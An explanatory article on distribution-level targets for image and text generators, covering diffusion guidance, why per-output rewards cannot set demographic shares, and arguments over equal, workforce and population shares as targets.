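# Distribution-level targets for text-conditioned generation

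## Why one prompt needs a target for many outputs

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt settles some features of the picture and leaves the rest open, so running it again gives a different picture. Over several hundred runs, a certain share of the pictures show men and a certain share show people over fifty. A distribution-level target specifies what these shares should be, for example that half of the doctors should be women. Research on these targets deals mostly with pictures of people, but the same question arises for the colour of a car, or for whether the hero of a generated story is a man or a woman.

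The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies only the medium and the occupation. It leaves open the doctor's age, gender, skin tone and clothing, as well as the room, the light and the camera angle. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue that no description of reasonable length could avoid leaving such details open, and they point out that English does not require a writer to give a person's gender. A photograph can leave less unspecified, since a photo of a face has to show some skin tone. They describe two responses. One is to keep the picture as vague as the words, with a stick figure or a person who faces away from the viewer. The other, which they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of pictures that together span the readings of the prompt. They expect the set to be more practical wherever a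 system can return several pictures, but they leave open which possibilities it should contain and how to measure its diversity.

Without such a set, users get defaults. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of "a doctor" consistently producing a man in a white coat and "a wedding cake" always producing a tall, white, tiered one. The paper classes any attribute that appears in a picture without support in the prompt as a hallucination. That definition is too strict for a single picture, because any picture of a doctor has to include details the prompt doesn't specify, and a picture of a man is a good answer to the prompt. The problem is that the same details appear every time, which can only be seen by comparing many pictures.

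### How a diffusion model produces a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and a sampling rule removes some of it, until a picture remains after a few dozen steps.

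*Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists three components of the common "latent" design. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a denoising network uses them at every step as it removes noise. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, so that denoising takes less computation, and expands the finished latent back into pixels. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, the same prompt produces different pictures. The survey therefore treats a text-to-image model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over pictures, which makes it possible to talk about the share of a prompt's pictures that have a given feature.

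The details a prompt leaves open settle at different times during denoising. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Its accuracy hardly changed between steps for facts stated in the prompt, but tended to rise at later steps for facts the prompt left out. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were largely readable by step 6, while clothing, hair, texture and colour became much more readable later. Yamamoto and colleagues note that a wrong answer at step 6 could mean either that the detail was not yet there or that the language model failed to extract it. The order is therefore better established than the exact timing.

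One more part of the machinery bears directly on shares. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, strengthens the pull of the prompt. During training, the procedure replaces the caption with an empty token in a random fraction of cases, so that a single network learns to denoise with a caption and without one. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one past the other:

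ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy latent, c the prompt, ε the network's noise prediction and w the guidance strength. At w = 0 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger w pushes the picture further from what the network would have produced without a prompt. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the technique as the standard way to control conditional diffusion models. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves the quality of individual samples but reduces diversity. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 also lowered diversity measures.

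The loss of diversity can also change the proportions of different kinds of picture. Roughly, guidance draws a picture x for a prompt c with probability proportional to p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w, where p(x | c) is the picture's probability without guidance and p(c | x) measures how strongly the picture suggests the prompt. This is an idealisation, since the real predictions need not correspond to any classifier. Suppose that 70% of the doctors in pictures generated without guidance are men, and that pictures of men suggest the word "doctor" 1.2 times as strongly as pictures of women. With w = 5, the odds in favour of men grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, about 2.5, and the share of men rises from 70% to 85%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a setting that an engineer picks for image quality could also change the gender balance.

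### Source distribution and target distribution

Measuring shares requires sorting the pictures into classes. An attribute is a property with a fixed list of classes, such as perceived gender or perceived age group. An attribute classifier is a model that assigns each picture to a class, usually with a probability. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) defines the source share p_i as the probability that a new output for a fixed prompt falls into class i. The source distribution p is the list of all the p_i. The target distribution q, which the user sets, is a list of the same length that also sums to one. A user of a hosted model does not know p and can only estimate it by generating many pictures and counting how many fall into each class.

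Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, did such a count for two commercial models, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Each model received four prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all with the word "photorealistic") 400 times each, and a face-analysis program classified the people in the 3,200 results. It classified over 96% of them as white. It classified 70.6% of the people from GPT Image as men, compared with 6.3% of those from Gemini. GPT Image's share of men also changed greatly with small changes in wording, with 99.2% for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

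These are shares of perceived classes, and they depend on which classes are listed. Balestri's program had two gender classes, as did the instructions that Jiang and colleagues gave to their own classifier, so people who fit neither class are missing from the count. The source shares may come from training data. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fall back on correlations in that data when a prompt is vague, and *DIMCIM* (2025), an evaluation framework, offers some support. In a model whose training data were known, it found that the attributes of the training images correlated strongly with the variety the model produced by default. It also found cases where more training images of a kind did not bring more variety.

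### Why a score for each image cannot produce a mixture

The usual way to change a generative model's behaviour is to score its outputs one at a time and train it to raise the average score. This works for sharpness or agreement with the prompt, but it cannot control what share of the outputs have a given attribute, because that share is a property of the whole set.

Let r_i be the average score of pictures in class i. The expected score of a randomly generated picture is then

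p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_k r_k

which is a weighted average of the class scores, with the shares as weights. A weighted average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it, and it reaches that number only when all the weight sits there. Take two classes, men with an average score of 0.8 and women with 0.6, and write p for the share of men. The expected score is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, a straight line that peaks at p = 1. Raising the women's score to 0.9 only tips the line the other way, to 0.9 − 0.1p, with its peak at no men at all. If both classes score 0.8, the line is flat: an even mixture scores 0.8, and so does a model that produces nothing but men. No pair of scores makes the even mixture the single best answer.

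One penalty on the shares themselves is the sum of (p_i − q_i)² over the classes, which is zero when every share equals its target and positive otherwise. With two classes, it simplifies to 2(p − q)², where p is the share of men and q is the target for that share.

| Share of men | Expected score, 0.6 + 0.2p | Penalty, target 50% men | Penalty, target 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
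| 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The curve works where the straight line fails because the effect of one more picture of a man now depends on how many there already are. An extra man lowers the penalty when the share of men is below the target and raises it when the share is above. The formula loses this property when applied to one picture at a time, because a single picture contains no information about the mixture. With a 70% target, a lone picture of a man has shares of 100% and 0% and gets a penalty of 0.18, while a lone picture of a woman gets 0.98. If p is the share of men, the average over many such pictures is 0.98 − 0.8p, which is again a straight line and is lowest when the model produces only men.

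The penalty also doesn't guarantee the target when training has other goals. If training maximises the expected score in the table minus λ times the 50% penalty, the best share of men is 0.5 + 0.05/λ. That share is 55% at λ = 1 and rises to 100% at λ = 0.1, where it is the same as it would be without the penalty.

Text-generation researchers made this argument first. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) separate "pointwise" conditions, which each text either meets or fails, from "distributional" ones, which only a collection can meet. In their example, every text must be about sports and half must mention a female character. The second condition has no meaning for a single text, and they conclude that rewards computed on individual outputs cannot enforce it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) excluded reward-maximising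 methods from its experimental comparison on tasks that required a certain share of texts to have a property, such as 50% mentioning a woman, because the methods' objective could not express those tasks.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the result for whole outputs instead of classes. The model with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. It would repeat itself even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output. They concede that one might want only the single best output for a translation or a summary, but this doesn't apply to "a photo of a doctor", which has no single best output.

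The argument applies only to scores that depend on one output and the original prompt. If a program first draws "man" or "woman" at random with the target probabilities, then scores the picture for agreement with that word, an ordinary per-sample objective is enough, because the random draw produces the mixture. Per-sample rewards can also reach a target if they are chosen for that purpose and combined with a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model. Finally, the theorem describes an optimum that training may never reach. Even so, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that language models trained on expected reward alone often settle on a small set of high-scoring responses, and *MIRO* (2025) argues that reward training of image models concentrates outputs in a similar way.

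*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) computes a penalty on each small batch of generated images, because the true output distribution is not available during training. The penalty is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the batch's shares and equal shares. Like the version without the root, it is lowest when the shares are equal.

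### What a target has to specify

The target "half of the doctors should be women" leaves at least three questions unanswered, and two systems can both meet it while producing very different outputs.

The sentence does not specify which prompts to count over. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of five hospital professions with six open-weight models, making 100 pictures for each combination of profession and wording, and sorted them by hand. In HiDream-I1-dev, every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man, whatever the wording. Pooling those two professions gives shares of exactly 50/50 and a penalty of zero, but each prompt alone has the worst penalty that a 50/50 target allows. Pooling can also hide differences between wordings for a single profession. HiDream's hospital directors were 43% men on average, which looks fairly even, but the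 share was 72% for the plain wording and 15% for "a beautiful portrait".

A target for each prompt is stricter than a pooled target. If every prompt meets the same q, the pool does too, but the pool can meet q even when individual prompts do not. A pooled target also depends on how often users request each prompt. If they ask for surgeons three times as often as for nurses, the HiDream pool becomes 75% men without any change to the model. Pooling can still make sense for someone filling a picture library who cares about the library as a whole. It is the wrong measure for stereotypes, because a stereotype links a particular word to a particular kind of person.

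Then there is the matter of several attributes at once. A target may give shares for each attribute alone (marginal targets) or for every combination (a joint target). Suppose the goal is half women and half men, half young and half old. Both of these models meet it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 50% | 25% |
| Old women | 0% | 25% |
| Young men | 0% | 25% |
| Old men | 50% | 25% |

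In model A every woman is young and every man is old. Anyone who checks gender and age separately will find nothing wrong. Only a joint target rules this out, and the number of combinations in a joint target grows quickly as attributes are added. Jiang and colleagues used two genders, two age groups and four racial categories, which makes 16 combinations, each with a target share of 6.25%. They asked HiDream-O1-Image for a professional headshot of a person working in medicine or healthcare, with no mention of demographics. Only 3 of the 16 combinations appeared in 1,000 pictures, all of them young women, so HiDream-O1-Image fails the marginal targets as well. A method that only re-weights or selects among these pictures would have no men and no old women to work with.

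The target may also describe how the outputs in one batch relate to each other. Suppose a website shows four pictures per request, with a target of 50% women. If each picture is drawn independently, only 37.5% of batches show two women and two men (6 of the 16 equally likely sequences). Half of the batches split three to one, and one in eight shows a single gender. A fixed quota would give two and two every time. The long-run share is 50% in both cases, and it would also be 50% if requests alternated between four men and four women, so the share alone doesn't determine which mix a user sees in a batch.

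A quota suits a page that people look at as a unit, but a page of four pictures cannot match a 30% target, since the closest possible shares are 25% and 50%. If the quota always rounded to the nearest whole number, a group with a 5% target would never appear on such a page. When each request produces only one picture, a quota within the request is meaningless, and a 50% target becomes a random draw.

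Matching the target proportions too closely in a set of synthetic data can distort a measurement. Jiang and colleagues simulated an audit of face-recognition software, which compares pairs of faces and sometimes mistakes two people for one (a false match). They drew sets of 50 generated faces, with the 16 combinations equally likely, and treated each face as a different person. In the HiDream pictures, the false-match rate was 94.7% for two faces from the same combination, which suggests that those faces looked very alike, and 0.5% for two faces from different combinations. The overall rate therefore depends mainly on how often a pair shares a combination. With independent draws, 1 in 16 pairs (6.25%) does, and the false-match rate is 6.4%. Matching the proportions as closely as possible puts three or four faces in each combination, so only 54 of the 1,225 pairs (about 4.4%) share one, and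 the measured rate drops to 4.7%. That is too low, because a random sample would contain more pairs that share a combination.

### Shares, variety and coverage

Much research on image generators aims to increase diversity without specifying what share of the outputs should be of each kind. That goal differs from matching a target distribution, and a method can achieve one without the other.

Variety in general means that the pictures differ from one another. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) collects human judgements of how diverse a model's outputs are in a given attribute, and uses them to test automatic measures based on the Vendi Score. That score is calculated from the similarity of every pair of pictures and is roughly the effective number of different pictures in the set. If pictures of the same class count as identical and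 pictures of different classes as wholly different, an even split between two classes scores 2, and a 90/10 split scores about 1.4 whichever class is larger. Because the score is always highest at equal shares, it would rank an even split above a 70/30 split even when 70/30 is the target.

A model can meet a 50/50 gender target and still be useless if it only alternates between one fixed picture of a man and one fixed picture of a woman. Jiang and colleagues therefore also require the returned pictures within each class to follow the same distribution as the original model's pictures of that class. This preserves the variety the model already had among its female doctors, for example, but doesn't add any.

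Coverage requires only that every class appear at least once, so a set of 100 pictures with 97 white cars, one red, one blue and one black covers four colours. A model may also be able to produce a class that is missing from its default outputs, so *DIMCIM* measures ability and default behaviour separately. An older diffusion model, LDM2.1, varied the colour little when the prompt mentioned only a refrigerator, but produced the various colours well when asked for them. A model that can produce the classes but doesn't produce them in the target shares by default is the most promising starting point for methods that steer existing models. Random sampling can also leave gaps in coverage. With 16 equally likely combinations and independent draws, it takes about 54 pictures on average to see every combination, so a batch of 16 that lacks some of them is no evidence that the model misses its target.

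More variety can move a model away from the right shares. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduces the DivBench benchmark, found that most models show too narrow a range of people when the prompt doesn't specify who to show. It also found that methods for adding diversity often add too much and produce implausible people, especially for prompts tied to a particular history or culture. A method that simply maximises variety treats "a photo of a doctor", where the original model's range may be too narrow, the same way as "a portrait of a medieval pope", where a narrow range is correct.

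## Which distribution should be the target

"A photo of a doctor" and "a portrait of a medieval pope" call for different mixtures of people, so someone has to choose the right shares for each prompt. A discrepancy can measure the distance to any list of shares that sums to one, so the mathematics doesn't determine which list to use. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, call this the missing-target problem and illustrate it with text. They asked six language models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each, and women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. The target share of women could be 33.0%, their share of current US chief executives; 49.8%, their share of US residents; or 50.0%, an equal split between two categories. One could also hold that no figure applies.

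All six models overshoot all three figures, so the choice of target affects only the size of the error. For a model that wrote 40% women, it would also affect the direction, since 40% is above women's share of the workforce but below their share of the population.

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers commonly chose one of two targets, mostly without defending the choice: equal shares for every group, or shares that mirror census or labour statistics. They also warn that a model can reach a 50/50 split between two groups and still serve one of them badly.

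### Equal shares

Equal shares can be set without population statistics or a decision about which population matters. They also make small groups visible. In the US census categories that Zheng and colleagues use, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of the population. At that share, a set of 100 pictures has about a 17% chance of including anyone from this group. Equal shares over the eight census categories would make the group 12.5% of the pictures.

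The main objection to equal shares is that the result depends on how the categories are drawn. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) started from the seven race categories in FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces. Their classifiers had difficulty distinguishing some of these, so they merged the seven into four and gave each an equal share.

| Group | Equal shares over seven categories | Equal shares over four classes |
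|---|---|---|
| White, Middle Eastern and Latino together | 42.9% | 25% |
| East Asian and Southeast Asian together | 28.6% | 25% |
| Black | 14.3% | 25% |
| Indian | 14.3% | 25% |

Merging the classes to work around a limit of the classifier raised the target for Black faces from 1/7 to 1/4, although nobody had argued that Black people should appear more often. The merged target also sets no proportions within a class, so a model could meet it without producing any Middle Eastern or Latino faces.

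A target of equal shares across official categories depends on the country, because countries draw the categories differently. The US list has eight categories, one of them Asian, so the target would be 12.5% Asian. The Canadian list has 13, and seven are Asian (South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, West Asian, Korean and Japanese), so the target would be 54% Asian.

Zheng and colleagues also object that giving each category the same share makes each member of a small category count for more than each member of a large one. With the US categories, one Pacific Islander would count about 300 times as much as one white resident. Their US source has four categories for sexual orientation, so equal shares would make 75% of characters something other than heterosexual, compared with 5.7% of adults in the underlying survey.

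Population shares do not have this defect. If a census office splits a category in two, the new shares add up to the old one and every other share stays the same. For gender, with two categories, population shares and equal shares are practically the same target (49.8% and 50.0%), which may be why 50/50 is so often used without justification. Equal shares are easier to justify when the categories matter in themselves, for instance in a test set used to measure a face classifier's error rate with equal precision for every group.

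### Shares of current jobholders

A target taken from official labour statistics would make the pictures of a job resemble the people who do it, and it could be checked against something outside the model. But it would require large changes to existing models. According to Smith and colleagues, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of their shares in the US workforce.

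Occupational shares also depend on how occupations are categorized. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 20 occupations, notes that one of its official figures, 48%, combines subfields with very different gender compositions. A picture may show someone from a subfield where the share is far from 48%.

The deeper objection to matching labour statistics is that unfair barriers may have affected who got the jobs. A model that reproduces the figures also reproduces the effects of any such barriers in its pictures. Zheng and colleagues base their case against occupational shares on this, as part of a longer argument about what any target needs.

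### How Zheng and colleagues derive a target

A reference records what some population looks like, while a target sets what outputs ought to look like. To turn a reference into a target, an evaluator has to make four commitments.

The evaluator first has to state what the outputs distribute and for what use. A character that a model invents has no true gender or religion, so no single output is an error. Over many outputs, though, some kinds of people appear as CEOs and others never do. Zheng and colleagues say the outputs distribute the possibility of being shown in a role within a named society. They draw on the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who wrote in 1978 of the "symbolic annihilation" of women by the mass media. They declare an ordinary use, inventing a present-day character for a general audience, which excludes historical reconstruction, writing for a particular audience and simulating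 a workforce.

This step is sound, but it leaves open who benefits. An invented CEO gains nothing from existing, so any benefit goes to readers or to real people who share the character's attributes. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that a matching share benefits all of them equally.

The second commitment determines whose representation counts. The evaluator has to name a population, define who belongs to it, and justify choosing those people for the declared use. An accurate statistic is not enough, because a census of a country's residents and a tally of how films have portrayed them could both be accurate. Using the tally as the target would mean repeating the films' choices.

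Zheng and colleagues accept the resident population as a possible target under this test. In the prompt "a CEO in the United States", they read "the United States" as naming the public that the outputs represent, and "CEO" as restricting only what the character does. They then assume that leaving out members of that public matters, so treating a group of residents as incompatible with the role needs a justification.

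Zheng and colleagues reject the group shares among current CEOs as a target. Education, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination all affect who becomes a CEO, and the final percentage doesn't separate acceptable causes from unacceptable ones. They borrow a model from Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's work on fair decision-making, in which group differences can arise while people develop their abilities, when someone measures those abilities, and when someone decides whom to select. A workforce figure combines differences from all three stages. Zheng and colleagues would accept it as a target if the evaluator stated that the aim was to match the workforce, as in a labour-market simulation.

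Next comes the question of how much weight each member gets. Without a defended reason to treat residents differently, each resident counts the same, which gives

target share of category a = residents in category a ÷ all residents

The formula doesn't include the role, so the target is the same for CEOs, nurses and cleaners. This follows from the premise of equal weight. Someone who rejects occupational statistics could still defend different shares for different roles on other grounds. A minimum share for small groups is one possibility, but it becomes a target only once someone specifies which groups it covers, how high the minimum is and how to divide the rest.

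The last commitment is the choice of categories and a data source, which turns the rule into numbers. The 49.8% for women comes from population estimates by sex, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for the gender expressed in the models' texts. They set no target where no suitable source exists. Of 12 countries or regions, they found usable sources for religion in 11, for sexual orientation in six and for race or ethnicity in five. For pictures, Nizam and Davis (2026) point out in *Who Defines Fairness?* that the statistics use racial categories while a picture shows skin tone, so matching one does not guarantee matching the other.

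Even then, a gap between outputs and target isn't yet unfairness. Zheng and colleagues say that this conclusion needs two more premises:

- Distance from the fully justified target has to be the right measure of unfairness. This is open to dispute, because a model can match every share and still portray a group through stereotypes. In text, a model that rarely mentions religion can also get the same score as one that mentions it every time.
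- The computed number has to be close to that distance. This requires enough outputs, statistics that really describe the chosen public, and no better-justified target that the evaluator has overlooked.

Generating more outputs fixes only the sampling problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore report distances from a target and do not call any model unfair.

### What a defender of descriptive accuracy could answer

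The history behind occupational shares isn't enough to rule them out, because, as Zheng and colleagues concede, borders, migration and census practices have a history too. Their argument instead distinguishes the two populations by declared use. They chose a use that represents the general public, so the relevant population is the general public rather than current jobholders. They acknowledge that the words "in the United States" do not force this reading. Someone who reads "a CEO in the United States" as "one of the people who run American companies" has also named a population and a condition of membership, and arrives at 33.0%.

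The population target looks odd when applied to age, because the resident population includes children and some of the CEOs would therefore be children. Zheng and colleagues did not test age, and they limit their claim to attributes that the role implies nothing about. They could add that a target for age should be based on adults, or on people old enough for the job. A defender of accuracy can then ask why the role should affect the target for age but not for other attributes. A possible reply is that being a child is incompatible with running a company and being a woman is not. That reply rules out a target of zero for women, but it doesn't settle whether the target should be 33% or 50%.

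A second answer is based on how pictures affect viewers. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the real make-up of groups. If viewers treat pictures as evidence, a set in which half the CEOs are women suggests that women have already reached equality in that job. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments. Participants looked at six generated pictures of people in one profession and then answered a question about it, such as what percentage of accountants in the US are men. Those who saw inclusive sets showed less bias than those who saw non-inclusive ones.

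Both sides can use that result. It suggests that a few pictures can shift beliefs about a real workforce, which is why the defender wants accurate ones. It also suggests that diverse pictures can weaken a stereotype, or at least avoid strengthening it. Which effect matters more depends on what viewers already believe. If they think 10% of CEOs are women, a set of pictures showing 50% women could move their estimate closer to the true 33%, but the same set could only mislead people who already know the true figure.

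Users' preferences support using current statistics as the target, at least for gender. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) distinguish three standards for pictures of social categories: current statistics, equal proportions, and active promotion of diversity. They found that users prefer the real proportions. This is good evidence about what people expect from a tool, but weaker evidence about what is fair, because most users may not belong to the group portrayed.

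Descriptive accuracy is harder to defend as a target outside ordinary jobs. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin. A descriptive target for that prompt would have to come from arrest or conviction records, which reflect policing as well as theft. Few people would want a generator to match those records, and a defender of accuracy who makes an exception here has accepted that accuracy alone doesn't justify using a statistic as a target.

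Zheng and colleagues are right that using occupational shares as the target requires a declared purpose. Those shares suit an illustration for an article about who runs American companies, because readers will take the pictures as a record, but they are a poor fit for a children's book about jobs. The population target needs a declared purpose just as much, and Zheng and colleagues agree that giving every resident equal weight is not a neutral default. The population target also requires a specified place. Their prompts all name one, but "a photo of a doctor" does not, and the world's population would give very different racial shares from the population of the user's country.

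### How much the choice changes the numbers

AP-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, measures how far current language models are from population shares and how much that distance depends on the choice of target. It covers 12 countries or regions and six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner. For each combination, six models wrote short stories and character descriptions under two kinds of prompt, with 30 repetitions each, for a total of 51,840 texts. One kind of prompt didn't mention demographics, and the other told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without specifying what they should be.

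The main results come from the second kind, because without the instruction the texts seldom stated anything except gender. These results show what the models choose when they have to, which may differ from what they would imply without the instruction. Another language model extracted the labels from explicit statements only, without guessing from names. One of the researchers checked 432 of the texts by hand. Averaged over the attributes, 90.5% of the extracted labels were right, and the extraction found 94.5% of the labels it should have found.

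The discrepancy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p_i for the model's shares, q_i for the target and m_i for the average of the two, it is

½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. A model that generates only women scores 0.31 against a 50/50 target. A model that always picks the same category scores 0.55 if that category's target is 25%.

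| Model | Distance from equal shares | Distance from population shares | Average change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.508 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.486 | 0.554 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.487 | 0.556 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.330 |

The scores average race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with equal weight. All six models are far from population shares. Chance can't explain the gap, because a model that matched the targets exactly would score at most about 0.033 with samples of this size.

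A cell in the last column is one attribute for one combination of place, role and text format. Replacing population shares with equal shares lowers each model's overall score by only 0.04 to 0.07. The average cell's score changes by about 0.3, but some scores rise and others fall, so the changes partly cancel. For sexual orientation in the US, a model that wrote only heterosexual characters would score 0.03 against population shares, which is nearly perfect, and 0.55 against equal shares. A model that wrote only gay or lesbian characters would go from 0.93 to 0.55. If an evaluator accepts cells that score below a cut-off of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the swap changes the verdict for 12.8% to 40.0% of cells, weighted as in the overall score.

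The choice of target affects the ranking of the models less than it affects whether each model passes. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swap places in the ranking when the target changes. A reader may therefore be able to find the model closest to a reasonable target without deciding which target is right, but would need to decide before judging whether a model's output for nurses in Brazil passes.

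Zheng and colleagues report gender separately. Without any demographic instruction, the distance from the population's sex ratio ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT. GPT's distance is close to the 0.31 that a model would get by writing only one gender for each combination of role and place. Using equal shares of men and women as the target would give practically the same result.

### A user's own purpose

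If the right target depends on the use, the person who knows the use could set it. A hospital that prints a brochure for local patients may want the pictures to resemble those patients. A film researcher may want pictures of surgeons to match the profession's demographic shares in 1950. Zheng and colleagues list other groups that a declared use could make relevant, including citizens, speakers of a language, the intended audience and the people exposed to a deployed system. Shen and colleagues also reject a single answer, saying that absolute equality may not always be ideal. To show that their method can reach other targets, they set one of 75% young and 25% old people, without arguing for those numbers.

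Nizam and Davis, whose system lets users declare a target before it writes the prompts, argue that the choice of target should be visible so that others can dispute it. They don't claim to know the correct shares, and they admit that a user may declare a biased target. A declaration can also be insincere, because someone who dislikes the result of one stated use can state another. Publishing the declaration lets others notice this but doesn't prevent it.

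The bigger difficulty is that most people who type "a photo of a doctor" will not think about shares, so a system that accepts declared targets still needs a default. Its designers still have to choose between equal, occupational and population shares.

Like the user, the people shown in generated pictures have a stake in the choice of target, and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives them the decision. Three organisations took part, representing people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the US. Each assembled a library of 400 real photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. A chosen representative then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. Its scores agreed with the communities' ratings significantly better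 than widely used automatic measures did.

The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students in education and at work, to counter the belief that schooling them is pointless. A target for the share of blind people in the images would not ensure this, since a model could meet it with pictures of blind people begging. A weakness of the method is that one person's ratings represent a whole community, although the representatives consulted members beforehand.

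### No target at all

One argument for having no target is that no single picture of a doctor is wrong. Another is that any target requires someone to sort people into disputed categories and decide what share each should have. An evaluator can avoid setting shares by reporting how concentrated the outputs are or how many categories appear. For example, Google's report on its image model *Imagen 3* (2024) gives the percentage of prompts for which every picture falls into the same class of perceived age, gender or skin tone. This measure catches the most extreme cases, but it doesn't count a prompt that yields 99 men and one woman as skewed by gender.

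Such measures can also reintroduce a target. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, peaks when all categories have equal shares, as does the Vendi Score. Anyone who tunes a model to raise such a measure is therefore targeting equal shares across whatever categories it uses.

A model without a target still produces some distribution, and the existing defaults are hard to defend. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with labour statistics for 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures correlated strongly with their share in the workforce (0.87), but the models exaggerated the existing imbalances. The defaults therefore neither describe the workforce accurately nor show men and women in equal shares.

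They also do not reliably match what people have in mind. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), respondents sorted Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "person" into rows by how well each fit their own idea of a person. The picture they most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th in similarity to the model's other pictures. The one ranked third in similarity usually ended up near the bottom.

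Defaults also shift with details that have nothing to do with who should appear, as Balestri's counts showed for small changes in wording. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used the image generator Midjourney and specified no gender in its prompts. Men appeared in 82.1% of the portraits when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role. In a side test, Zheng and colleagues gave a single language model matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women made up 68.4% of the characters in English and 43.2% in Chinese.

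## Who sets the target in deployed systems

Several parties usually influence how a system responds to a request for a picture. One company trains the model and adds instructions and filters. Another may build a product with it, and that company's customers type the prompts. Governments and the people shown in the pictures also have some influence.

| Who | Where they can act | Whose pictures change |
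|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, further training, hidden instructions, automatic rewriting of prompts | Everyone's |
| Company that builds on the model | Text it adds to prompts, selection among finished pictures | Its customers' |
| User | Wording of the prompt, personal settings | The user's own |
| Public authority | Laws, conditions for buying software | Those from products it regulates or buys |
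| People depicted | Opt-outs, surveys, complaints | Depends on what the developer accepts |

Developers can shift the shares without meaning to. When OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, the filter created or amplified demographic biases. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives the prompt "a ceo" as an example. A likely cause is that the filter removed sexual images, in which women appear disproportionately often. OpenAI tried to undo the shift the filter caused, but left the biases of the original data for later work.

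A company that builds a product on a model inherits the model's output distribution. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a prototype that turned a job title into a hiring post with a picture. In repeated tests, the window cleaner was a young white man, the childcare worker was a woman, and the welder was always a man. Each small business would have seen only its own posts, so only the company behind the tool could have noticed the pattern.

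The people depicted have the least control over the target. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), public figures can opt out of being depicted by the image model, but groups such as nurses or Nigerians have no comparable option.

### OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2

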